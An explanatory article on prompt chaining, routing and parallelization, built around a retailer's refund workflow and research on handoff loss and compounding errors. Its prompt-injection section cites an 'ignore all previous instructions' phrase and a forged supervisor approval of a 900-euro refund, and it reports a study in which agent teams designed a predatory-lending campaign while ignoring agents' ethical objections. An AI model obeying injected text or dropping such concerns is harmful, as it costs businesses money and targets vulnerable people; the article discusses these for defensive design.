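# Prompt Chaining, Routing and Parallelization in AI Workflows, and Their Effect on Risk

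## What are prompt chaining, routing and parallelization?

Prompt chaining, routing and parallelization are three ways of combining several requests to a language model in one program. In prompt chaining, the requests run one after another, each working on the output of the one before. Routing classifies an incoming item, such as a customer's message, and sends it down one of several prepared paths. Parallelization runs several requests at the same time and combines the results. Developers mix the three in software that answers customers, processes documents or reviews code. The arrangement they choose affects safety as well as quality and cost, because it determines which text each request receives and which requests can lead to a payment or a deleted file.

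### Model calls and tools

A model call sends text to a language model and gets text back. The input text is called the context, and it includes the developer's instructions, the user's message, any documents, and any results from earlier steps that the program has added. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training. Nothing carries over between calls, so if a later step needs a result from an earlier one, code has to add that result to the later step's context.

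A tool is a function that the surrounding program makes available, such as a search of an order database or a bank transfer. To use one, the model outputs a request with the tool's name and input values, and ordinary code runs the tool. Code can also run a tool without a request from a model. *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for the AI company Anthropic in December 2024, treats a model with tools, document retrieval and memory as the basic building block of larger systems, which are arrangements of calls to that block.

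### Workflows and agents

The guide sorts these arrangements by what picks the next step. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes which model calls and tools run, and in what order. In an agent, the model itself decides what to do next and which tools to use. It typically works in a loop, requesting a tool, reading the result and choosing again, until the job is done or the system reaches a limit. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable behaviour. Agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted, but Anthropic warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound. For many applications it recommends neither, because one well-prepared model call is enough.

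Elsewhere people use the word "agent" much more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post about the guide, also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. Research papers also use it loosely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey covering 86 systems in live or pilot use and interviews with 20 teams. It calls all of the systems agents, even though 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and it describes the usual design as a static workflow. A cap on steps isn't quite the same as a fixed path, and the respondents probably leaned toward the researchers' own professional networks, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how common workflows are. According to the study, the designs were simple because organizations deliberately gave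 up some capability to keep control.

A workflow follows a fixed path, but models can still make decisions within each step. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a workflow to an assembly line, where workers make decisions at their own stations but somebody designed the line beforehand. A step can contain an agent with its own tools, as long as code determines what comes before and after. Using code to set the order limits what any one model output can trigger, but it is harder to say whether it makes the whole system safer.

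### Prompt chaining

Imagine an online retailer whose software answers customer e-mails and can pay refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. One model call could in principle read the message, judge the claim and write the answer, but the developer splits the job up. The first part of the refund path looks like this:

```
details  = model("Extract the order number, item and complaint.", email)
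if not order_belongs_to(details.order, sender):      # gate
    send_to_person(email) and stop
policy   = look_up_policy(details.item)              # plain code, no model
decision = model("Does the policy allow a refund? How much?",
                 details, policy)
```

This is a prompt chain because the call that decides on the refund uses the output of the call that extracted the details. The deciding call never receives the e-mail itself, although the extracted complaint may repeat the customer's words. The line that begins with "if" is a gate, a check between two steps that passes an output on, rejects it or returns it for another try. Here it is ordinary code that compares the order number with the sender's account. A model call could also serve as a gate, for instance by judging whether the complaint makes sense.

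Anthropic recommends chaining for tasks that divide cleanly into fixed sub-tasks. Chaining is slower because each step waits for the one before, but it is meant to improve accuracy by giving each call an easier job. The company's examples are writing marketing copy that a second call translates, and outlining a document, checking the outline against set criteria, and then writing the full text. Its 2026 guide also recommends first trying the whole task as a single call, with the steps written into the prompt, and splitting it only if that proves unreliable. Both guides are based on the company's experience with customers and include no measurements of how much chaining improves accuracy.

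### Routing

Most of the retailer's e-mails have nothing to do with refunds. People ask about delivery times, or can't get a product to work. So a classifying step comes before everything else:

```
label = model("Answer with one word: question, refund or fault.", email)
if   label == "question": answer_question(email)
elif label == "refund":   handle_refund(email)
elif label == "fault":    technical_support(email)
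else:                     send_to_person(email)
```

The first call's output determines which of the existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. If the model returns a word other than the three expected, the last line handles it. Each branch can have its own instructions and tools, and in the retailer's system only the refund branch can access payments.

Anthropic recommends routing when inputs fall into distinct categories that need separate handling, and when a model or a conventional classifier can tell them apart accurately. Its first example is customer service, where general questions, refund requests and technical support requests go to different processes. Without routing, improving the prompt for one kind of message can make responses to another kind worse.

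A router can also sort questions by difficulty, sending common ones to a small, cheap model and unusual ones to a stronger model. Pan and colleagues found that 59% of the deployed systems used more than one model, and one team they interviewed routed questions this way to save money. Other teams used several models for other reasons, such as combining a language model with a speech model, or keeping an old model in service because prompts built around it would break on a new one.

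### Parallelization

Suppose the deciding call has approved a refund for the kettle. Before any money moves, the retailer wants three more checks, and since none of them needs the results of the others, they can run side by side:

```
run at the same time:
    policy_ok = model("Does this decision follow the policy?",
                      decision, policy)
    fraud_ok  = model("Does this claim look honest?",
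                      email, order_history)
    tone_ok   = model("Is this message free of threats and distress?",
                      email)
if policy_ok and fraud_ok and tone_ok:               # aggregator
    pay(details.order, decision.amount)
else:
    send_to_person(email) and stop
```

The tone check is there because a customer who threatens to sue or sounds desperate should hear from a person. The code that combines the three outputs is called the aggregator. In this case, a single failed check makes it stop the payment. An aggregator can also be a model call that reads all the outputs and summarizes them.

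When each parallel call does a different part of the task, as here, Anthropic speaks of sectioning. Voting is the name for several calls doing the same task, with a rule that picks the answer. The retailer could put the policy check to a vote:

```
votes     = run 3 times at once:
                model("Does this decision follow the policy?",
                      decision, policy)
policy_ok = at least 2 of the 3 votes are "yes"
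```

In voting, the rule for combining the results matters as much as the calls themselves. Anthropic's examples of voting are checking code for security holes, where several different prompts each flag any problem they find, and judging whether content is inappropriate. A developer who acts on a single flag will catch more real problems, but also get more false alarms, than one who requires a unanimous vote.

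According to the guide, sectioning suits sub-tasks that can run at the same time for speed, and complex tasks where each consideration benefits from its own call. In its guardrail example, one call answers the user while another screens the same message for inappropriate requests. Anthropic says this tends to work better than a single call doing both. The 2026 guide advises against parallel calls when the steps need to build on each other's work. It also tells developers to choose the aggregation rule before they build anything, because otherwise they may get contradictory outputs with no way to resolve them.

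### When the model starts to shape the workflow

In all of the code so far, the developer decided how many calls a refund takes. Two further patterns in Anthropic's guide loosen that.

In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call writes a draft, another criticises it against set criteria, and the draft goes back for revision until it passes. The retailer might use this loop for its replies, with the evaluator checking each draft against the refund policy. Code still fixes the order of the calls, but the evaluator's output determines how many times the loop runs. Anthropic recommends limiting the number of rounds, because an evaluator can keep finding small faults long after the text has stopped improving. In the experiments in *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026), a direct answer took one model call and an evaluator-optimizer loop took up to seven.

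In the orchestrator-workers pattern, one call, the orchestrator, splits a task into sub-tasks, and other calls, the workers, carry them out. The orchestrator then combines the results. *NALAR* (Agarwal, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) gives a short program of this kind for software development. A planner receives a request, such as adding a new login method to a website, and returns a list of sub-tasks. The program sends each sub-task to its own developer agent, which writes code and has it tested. The program resends any sub-tasks that fail their tests, and merges the code only once every sub-task has passed. If it reaches a limit on retries first, the whole request fails. A programmer wrote this sequence in advance, but the number of workers and what each one works on depend on the planner's output, so they aren't known until the program is running.

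In some newer systems, a model chooses or even designs the workflow. Taparia and colleagues trained a small network to pick a workflow, a set of tools and a budget for each query. In May 2026, Anthropic added "dynamic workflows" to its coding product, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the model writes a script that can run tens to hundreds of agents in parallel, and the developer Jarred Sumner used such scripts to move about 750,000 lines of software to another programming language in eleven days. The product's documentation distinguishes these workflows from ordinary agents by "who holds the plan". Once the script starts, its loops and branches are as fixed as in any workflow, but a model wrote it minutes earlier, and depending on the settings, a person may not review it first. The distinction between workflows and agents is still useful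 for classifying these systems, but a system can now be a workflow without a person having designed its steps.

### Early history

Prompt chaining predates ChatGPT. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) defined it as breaking a complex task into smaller steps, each completed by a separate model run, with the outputs of earlier steps used as inputs to later ones. They took the idea from crowdsourcing, which divides large jobs among many workers, and they included classification for branching among their building blocks. In their study, 20 people either rewrote a piece of feedback or made language flashcards, once with a chain and once with a plain text box, using the same model. The chain gave the better result about 82% of the time, but people could also correct its intermediate results, so some of the gain may have come from those corrections. In *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues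 (2022) presented a tool that lets designers build chains as diagrams, with branches and calls to outside services, and warned that one unsafe output could cause errors in later steps. Within months, *MRKL Systems* (2022) described a router that sends inputs to expert modules and falls back on a general model when none fits, and *Language Model Cascades* (2022) treated combinations of model calls as programs with their own control flow. Harrison Chase published LangChain, a library for linking model calls, as a side project in the autumn of 2022, and *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) lists it next to Dust, a web service for building similar applications. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls that by the summer of 2023 developers were complaining that they wanted more control, and that his company began work on LangGraph, which it launched in early 2024.

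### Workflows as graphs

LangGraph's name comes from the way most of these frameworks represent a workflow, as a drawing of boxes and arrows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, make the drawing precise. The core of their definition has three parts:

- V, a set of steps. A step can be a model call, a tool call, a router, a pause for human approval, or a smaller workflow nested inside the larger one.
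- E, a set of arrows between steps, each of a stated type. Some arrows carry data and others pass control, and an arrow that leaves a router bears the label of its branch.
- Σ, the shared state, a set of named slots that several steps can read and write. Each slot has a rule for merging values that arrive at the same time.

Chen and colleagues also add labels for how a step behaves, such as whether it can run without a certain input. They found the same underlying graph in frameworks that look quite different, some using Python code and others a visual editor. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n, which let people with no programming experience connect ready-made boxes on a screen. The result is again a set of nodes and the dependencies between them.

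Each pattern has its own shape in such a graph. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which models workflows in the proof language Lean, has one type of arrow for sequences, one for branches, two for loops (the second leads from the end of the loop back to its start), and a fork and a join for parallel work. A chain is a series of sequence arrows, a router is a branch, parallel calls sit between a fork and a join, and an evaluator-optimizer cycle is a loop. Orchestrator-workers is harder to draw because, although the planner and the step that merges the results are fixed, the number of workers between them depends on the run. Agarwal and colleagues argue for this reason that a static graph suits such systems badly.

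In the retailer's system, the shared state is a case file for each e-mail, containing the order details, the decision and the results of the checks. Because the three checks finish at almost the same time, the file needs a separate slot for each result or a rule for merging them. Otherwise, one result can overwrite another. This is one of the faults in the connections between steps that Chen and colleagues built their tool to find.

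### The refund system and prompt injection

The table follows a refund request through the retailer's system. The third column shows where outside text enters, and the last shows what leaves.

| Step | What runs | Text from outside | What leaves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Model call | The e-mail | Nothing |
| Extract order details | Model call | The e-mail | Nothing |
| Gate on the order number | Code | The order number, from the e-mail | Nothing |
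| Look up policy | Code | The item's name, from the e-mail | Nothing |
| Decide | Model call | The complaint, as extracted | Nothing |
| Policy check | Model call | Whatever the decision repeats from the complaint | Nothing |
| Fraud check | Model call | The e-mail, and notes the customer typed into old orders | Nothing |
| Tone check | Model call | The e-mail | Nothing |
| Pay | Tool call, run by code | The order number, from the e-mail | Money |
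| Draft and send reply | Model call, then code | The e-mail | A message to the customer |

The e-mail is untrusted text, meaning text that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written. The authorised user here is the retailer, and anyone can send it an e-mail. Order notes are also untrusted because customers wrote them, though this is easy to overlook because the notes sit in the company's own database. The refund policy is not untrusted, as long as only staff can edit it.

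Untrusted text matters because a model receives it in the same context as the developer's instructions, and nothing in the model firmly separates the two. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a form of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model, and compares it to phishing, the fraudulent e-mails that trick people into giving away passwords. The text can be crude, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, or it can look like an ordinary business message. For example, the broken-kettle e-mail might end by saying that a supervisor has already approved a refund of 900 euros and that only the payment is outstanding. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly look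 like this second kind, which makes them hard to catch with a filter for suspicious phrases.

The sender of such an e-mail doesn't have or need access to the payment tool. If the false approval gets through the extraction step, changes the outcome of the model call that makes the decision, and passes the three checks, the retailer's own code makes the payment.

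## When does splitting a task into sub-tasks help, and when does it do harm?

Splitting the refund job into steps can cost the retailer money even without an attack. Suppose a customer ordered two kettles and writes that one arrived broken. The extraction step returns the order number, "2 kettles" as the item and "arrived broken" as the complaint. The deciding call receives only these details and the policy, so it approves a refund for both. The policy check compares the decision with the policy and finds no conflict. The fraud check reads the e-mail and rightly judges the claim honest, but it never receives the decision. The retailer therefore refunds a kettle that works. A single call with the e-mail, the order and the policy in its context might well have refunded only the broken one.

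### What a split buys

The best-measured benefit of splitting a task is a shorter context. Models tend to become less reliable as their input grows, though how much depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the same 100 arithmetic problems after varying amounts of irrelevant text, with inputs of up to about 63,000 tokens (words and word fragments). The share of wrong numbers stayed at around 5%, but the share of responses missing a required final line in a set format rose from zero to 25.5%. Most of those responses still contained the right number. Code usually reads the output in a workflow, so a right answer in the wrong format can be as useless as a wrong answer.

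Splitting a task also produces intermediate results that code can check. The retailer's gate works only because the extraction step outputs the order number separately. Splitting also gives each call just one job. Anthropic stresses this benefit, though it is hard to separate from the effect of a shorter prompt.

Splitting a task into a chain of steps adds delay, and the developer pays for more calls, each with its own instructions and often another copy of the same documents. The biggest drawback can be the loss of information that one step fails to pass to the next.

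### Information lost at handoffs

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in fixed prompt chains. The study ran 21 open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems, with two versions of each chain. In one version, every stage after the first received only the previous stage's output, while in the other it also received the original problem. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference in accuracy shows the loss from the handoffs.

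The largest loss came from Google's Gemma 3 12B in a four-stage chain. It solved 15.0% of the problems when each stage relied on the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when every stage also received the original problem. A single call solved 79.5%. The loss was statistically clear for 17 of 20 models on that set of problems and 16 of 20 on the other. To check whether longer prompts help by themselves, Bu and colleagues also added the problem with nearly all its words blanked out, but this recovered none of the lost accuracy.

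Much of the damage came from the wording of one stage. The first stage of a three-stage chain had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". Requiring it to list every relationship between the quantities as well reduced Gemma's loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0. In the kettle mistake, the extraction step likewise kept the quantity but dropped the fact that only one of the two was broken.

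If only one later stage can receive the original problem again, it should be the stage after the handoff that loses information. On all seven models tested, this worked better than giving the problem to the stage before the handoff. On one set of problems, giving it to the earlier stage was worse than not repeating it at all.

These models had at most 24 billion parameters and were doing mathematics. The loss was smaller on the only other task that could be measured cleanly. A refund system built on a leading model probably wouldn't lose 40 points, but Gemma 4 12B, one of the newest models tested, lost 37.

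Giving the deciding call the e-mail itself would probably prevent the retailer's error, but it would also put any injected instructions directly into the context of the call that approves payments. Because the extraction step's output is narrow, it loses information but also blocks some attacks. Having the extraction step report which of the items is affected would fix this particular error with much less exposure to injected instructions.

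### When shorter contexts outweigh the handoffs

Anchan and Sen model the trade-off by treating a job as a chain of L steps that succeeds only if every step does. A step fails with probability ε(c, b), where c is the length of its context and b is the number of tokens it may use for reasoning. A single agent keeps its whole history. It starts with a task statement of c₀ tokens and each step adds k more, so its context at step t is c₀ + kt. A split system starts a fresh context after every m steps, with a summary of s tokens from the previous agent. The handoff tax, h, is any harm the summary does apart from the effect of context length.

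Because every step has to succeed, the success probabilities multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the model works with g = −log(1 − ε), the loss from one step. With the same reasoning budget for each step and a handoff after every step, the totals are:

```
single agent:  G_single = g(c₀ + k) + g(c₀ + 2k) + ... + g(c₀ + Lk)
split system:  G_split  = g(c₀ + k) + (L − 1) × [g(c₀ + s + k) + h]

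probability that the whole job succeeds = e^(−G)
```

Splitting a task helps when the split system's total loss is smaller than the single agent's. At step t, the single agent's extra loss from its longer context is g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k), which Anchan and Sen call the attention tax. This tax grows or stays level as the job gets longer, while the handoff tax is the same at every boundary.

The paper's first theorem follows from this. If the attention tax eventually exceeds the handoff tax, there is a single threshold job length at and above which splitting at every step helps. If the attention tax never gets that high, splitting at every step never helps. A second theorem covers longer chunks, where one handoff reduces the attention tax on several steps. Some chunk size helps on long enough jobs if the total attention tax that a fresh agent could avoid is greater than h, even when a handoff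 after every step wouldn't be worthwhile. If a model's accuracy doesn't depend on context length, no split ever helps.

For the case where g rises in a straight line with slope λ, the model gives formulas for the break-even length and the best chunk size:

```
splitting at every step wins when   L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)
best chunk size for long jobs       m ≈ √(2h / (λk))
```

Anchan and Sen illustrate the two formulas with an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary has 300. They set λ at 0.000005 and h at 0.02, so each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%. The first formula gives 21.5, so one agent should handle a ledger of up to 21 transactions, and longer ledgers should be split. The second gives about 4.5, so on long ledgers each agent should handle four or five transactions before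 handing over to the next.

The model helps explain why researchers disagree about splitting tasks. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that one agent almost always matched or beat a team with the same amount of computation. The study's theoretical argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, and splitting can't help in that case. When the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, structured teams did better.

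Anchan and Sen also tested the model in an experiment with computer-generated ledgers, again using gpt-oss-20b. Some entries referred to earlier ones only by an identifier, so the system had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. One system worked through each ledger in a single conversation. The other started a new conversation every five transactions, which effectively makes it a fixed prompt chain. In the single conversation, the failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. The model predicted that splitting would break even at 10 transactions. The split system got the final balance right on 64% of ledgers with 20 transactions, 18% with 50 and 10% with 100, compared with 49%, 4% and 0% for the single conversation.

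Anchan and Sen also forecast how often the split system would get through a whole ledger with every balance handed over correctly and every transaction right, leaving aside percentage fees. The forecasts didn't use the split system's results, yet they were within nine percentage points of the actual rate at every ledger length. That is good for such a simple model, but Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs had finished. They also tried no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the break-even point remains untested. A stronger language model, whose accuracy falls more slowly as context grows, should break even at a longer ledger length.

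The effect of splitting on token use varied with the number of transactions. At 20 transactions, the split system generated about twice as many tokens as the single conversation, mostly in its notes. At 100, the two generated about the same number, but the split system processed only a tenth as much input because the single conversation had to reprocess its whole history at every step.

### Several samples or one longer run

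*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that when calls handle different parts of a job, none backs up another, so every one has to succeed. Several calls that do the same task can outvote a mistake, but the same tokens could also go to one call that reasons for longer. Anchan and Sen compare N calls with a budget of b tokens each to a single call with a budget of N × b tokens.

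As the number of parallel calls, N, grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches a floor, F, which is essentially the share of cases where a single call is wrong more often than right, so adding votes doesn't correct the error. The failure rate of the longer run also approaches a floor, ε∞, which remains however long the model reasons. With enough samples, parallel calls fail less often than the longer run if F is below ε∞, and more often if F is above it.

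F depends on how often the calls fail together. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, a single call fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation between calls is 0.12, so F is at most 3.1%, whatever the pattern of shared failures. If longer reasoning would still leave more than 3.1% of cases wrong, a large enough vote is the better use of the tokens. The theorem doesn't give the number of votes needed, so for three or five calls a developer would have to work out the comparison directly.

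### The scaling study

The broadest experiment on dividing work between agents comes from researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs.
- Centralized: an orchestrator divides the work among other agents and checks what they return.
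- Decentralized: the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate and try to agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 180 configurations on four benchmarks, according to Google's summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026). The revised version has 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All designs used the same tools and task prompts.

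The computing budgets were also only loosely matched, although Kim and colleagues describe them as matched. Their settings allow a single agent ten iterations, while a decentralized team gets three agents, three rounds and three iterations per round. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often overall, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used far more tokens. This makes the teams' gains less impressive and their losses more striking.

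The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the highest and lowest changes that Kim and colleagues report for a team. The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% is an increase of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Highest change | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralized | +57%, independent |
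| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralized | −35%, independent |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralized | −11%, independent |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralized |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

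The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but this average is of little use to a developer because the results for financial analysis and planning differ so much. Kim and colleagues rate these two benchmarks as almost equally complex, so complexity doesn't explain the gap. The traces (recorded runs) suggest another explanation.

In one planning task, the agent has to make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team split this task among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single instant lookup. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, which was the only necessary sub-task. The team used its budget on messages about a task that takes three steps. Crafting also changes the inventory, so on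 longer tasks each step depends on the result of the one before.

In the financial task, a single agent searched for news of a merger, moved on to company filings, and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. In the team, one agent researched regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations. Each could begin without the others' results, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

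*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. On Odysseys, a benchmark whose tasks divide well, using a team of agents raised success on easy tasks from 22.2% to 82.2%. On Online-Mind2Web, where the tasks are mostly sequential, success on medium tasks went from 50.8% to 51.5%.

### The 45% threshold

As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues also suggest that adding agents brings little benefit or does harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts success from the AI model's ability, the number of agents and tools, and other measurements. In the regression, adding agents helps slightly, but the benefit shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises and reaches zero at about 45%.

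The evidence for that exact point is thin. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the crucial interaction is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the fact that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues cite a related term that remains significant as confirmation, but it shows only that teams also tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well, not that teams lose their advantage. The table also has exceptions in both directions. Debate still helped a little on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and an orchestrator did harm on the command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time.

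The regression reportedly picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but it did worse outside the range of models used to fit it. For three newer models on the web research benchmark, it predicted that the hybrid design would win every time, but the hybrid never won. The broader idea that returns from adding agents fall as the single agent improves held up better. GPT-5.2, which succeeded on 45% of those tasks alone, gained 6.7% from its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Flash started at 34% and gained 41.2%. For a developer, the 45% figure is a reason to test a single agent first, but it can't replace that test.

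### What "error amplification" measured

The study's most quoted numbers are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues give an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, but the first figure does not mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes. Readers could easily get that impression from The Decoder's article about the first version, *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*, which reported that errors compound up to 17 times faster without information sharing.

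Teams of agents can't have failed 17.2 times, or even 4.4 times, as often as single agents on these benchmarks. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed on every task would have had less than twice their failure rate. Independent teams failed on 63%, about 1.2 times as often. The revised paper puts amplification, measured by failed tasks, at about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on an analysis of the tokens in the traces.

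In the regression, amplification did not significantly predict success (p = 0.658), and neither did its interaction with the number of tools. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant. But each design has only one amplification value, applied to all six benchmarks, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the designs.

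The independent design was also an unusually weak form of parallelization. Its aggregator joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so an error in one output went straight into the result. The 17.2 figure is therefore not evidence of how well voting works, and it doesn't apply to the retailer's three parallel checks, where a single failed check stops the payment.

### From agent teams to fixed workflows

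Kim and colleagues studied teams of agents that chose their own tools, and in some designs an orchestrator also divided the work at runtime. In a fixed workflow, the developer divides the work in advance and code passes the results along. The models use no tokens to discuss who does what, so the study's overhead figures and its 45% threshold don't transfer directly. A developer would also have seen that checking an inventory already in view doesn't require a separate agent. The lesson about dependencies still applies, because three parallel calls that need each other's results will fail whether a model or a programmer divided the work.

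Another difficulty is that a team usually makes many more calls than the single agent it is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of multi-agent systems, including this one. The audit found 123 cases in which a team beat a single run of one model and could also be compared with several sampled answers. In 53 of them, the second comparison showed no advantage for the team. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines with several samples or a matched budget. Many of these systems were debates, in which every agent receives the same question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents start with the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer, although the extra computation may still help. The agents in the financial task collected different documents, which is one reason to take that gain more seriously.

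The models in the scaling study are also at least about a year old, and their developers may not have trained them to work with other agents. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. Models trained this way may coordinate more efficiently, but training won't make a later step independent of an earlier one.

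### When no step considers the whole

Narrow sub-tasks can also weaken a model's ethical judgment. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports on a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, which compared single agents with teams on 12 simulated business and software tasks. The teams did better on the commercial goal and worse on ethics in all 12. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, which it identified as predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

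The researchers attribute this largely to the division of labour. An agent assigned to calculate financial projections did only that, and in the software tasks no agent was keeping track of the whole system's ethical goal. Some agents raised concerns, but others ignored their messages or left them out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, so better models seem to reduce the problem. These were again agent teams, but a fixed workflow can hide even more of the overall task, since each call receives only what the code sends it and can't request more.

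One remedy is for the retailer to add another check before payment that receives the e-mail, the order and the decision together. It would have a good chance of catching the second kettle. It would also read untrusted text, but it could only block a payment, never start one, so an e-mail that fooled it would leave the retailer no worse off than without the check.

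## How do errors build up along a prompt chain?

The retailer refunded a working kettle because one detail was lost at a handoff. A step can also fail when it has all the information it needs, and a longer chain has more chances to fail. The simplest estimate assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that one error makes the whole job fail. The probability that every step succeeds is then p × p for two steps and p^N for N steps.

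With p = 0.99, a ten-step chain succeeds 90.4% of the time, so a retailer using it for 1,000 refund requests a day would get about 96 wrong. The chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. With p = 0.999, the ten-step chain would get only about ten of the 1,000 requests wrong, and the chance of success doesn't fall below one half until 693 steps.

Solving p^H = s for H gives the length at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

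```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely shows in a test of single steps, but it allows a chain to be ten times longer and still succeed half the time. But chains must be much shorter when they need high reliability. At p = 0.99, a chain that must succeed 80% of the time can have 22 steps, while one that must succeed 99% of the time can have only one.

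### Hard cases and hard steps

Real errors are rarely independent, so the estimate can be far too low or too high. Suppose a model gets every step right on nine out of ten e-mails and every step wrong on the tenth, because that one is in a language the model reads badly. The average step accuracy is 90%, so the formula gives a ten-step chain a 35% chance of success. The true figure is 90%, however many steps the chain has.

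Test results that mix easy and hard tasks also make it difficult to tell how errors build up. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a human. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual evidence, a plot of success rate against task length, can't support that conclusion. If tasks differ in difficulty, the same curve can come from a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

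Zhao's remedy is to run each task several times. The more often runs of the same task disagree, the more of the variation comes from chance during the run rather than from differences between tasks. For five leading models, repeated runs suggest that risk rises as a task proceeds, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. The retailer could run the same 200 old e-mails through the chain five times each to find out whether a few e-mails always fail or many fail occasionally.

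Errors can also concentrate on particular steps. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for two puzzles and ran each move as a separate call that received only the current position, creating a prompt chain with very small steps. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves discs between three pegs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move, with up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, most moves almost never failed, but with 12 or more pieces on each side, a few failed more than half the time. Usually the model had made a simple copying mistake, dropping a piece from a long row of identical ones.

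A few such moves were enough to make the chain fail. It solved 14% of puzzles with 11 pieces per side and none with 12. Taking a majority vote at every move helped with 11 pieces but failed completely with 13, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake.

A call that receives only the current position can't detect an earlier call's mistake, so Pushkin and Abbé have the model plan further ahead. When repeated attempts at a move give different answers, their method asks for the next eight moves from both the current and the previous position, then takes the most common answer for the disputed move. This solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces but used about 15 times as many tokens as the plain chain. The method works partly because the model's accuracy on a move depends on where it starts. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in a larger puzzle right only half the time when it started at that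 move, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier.

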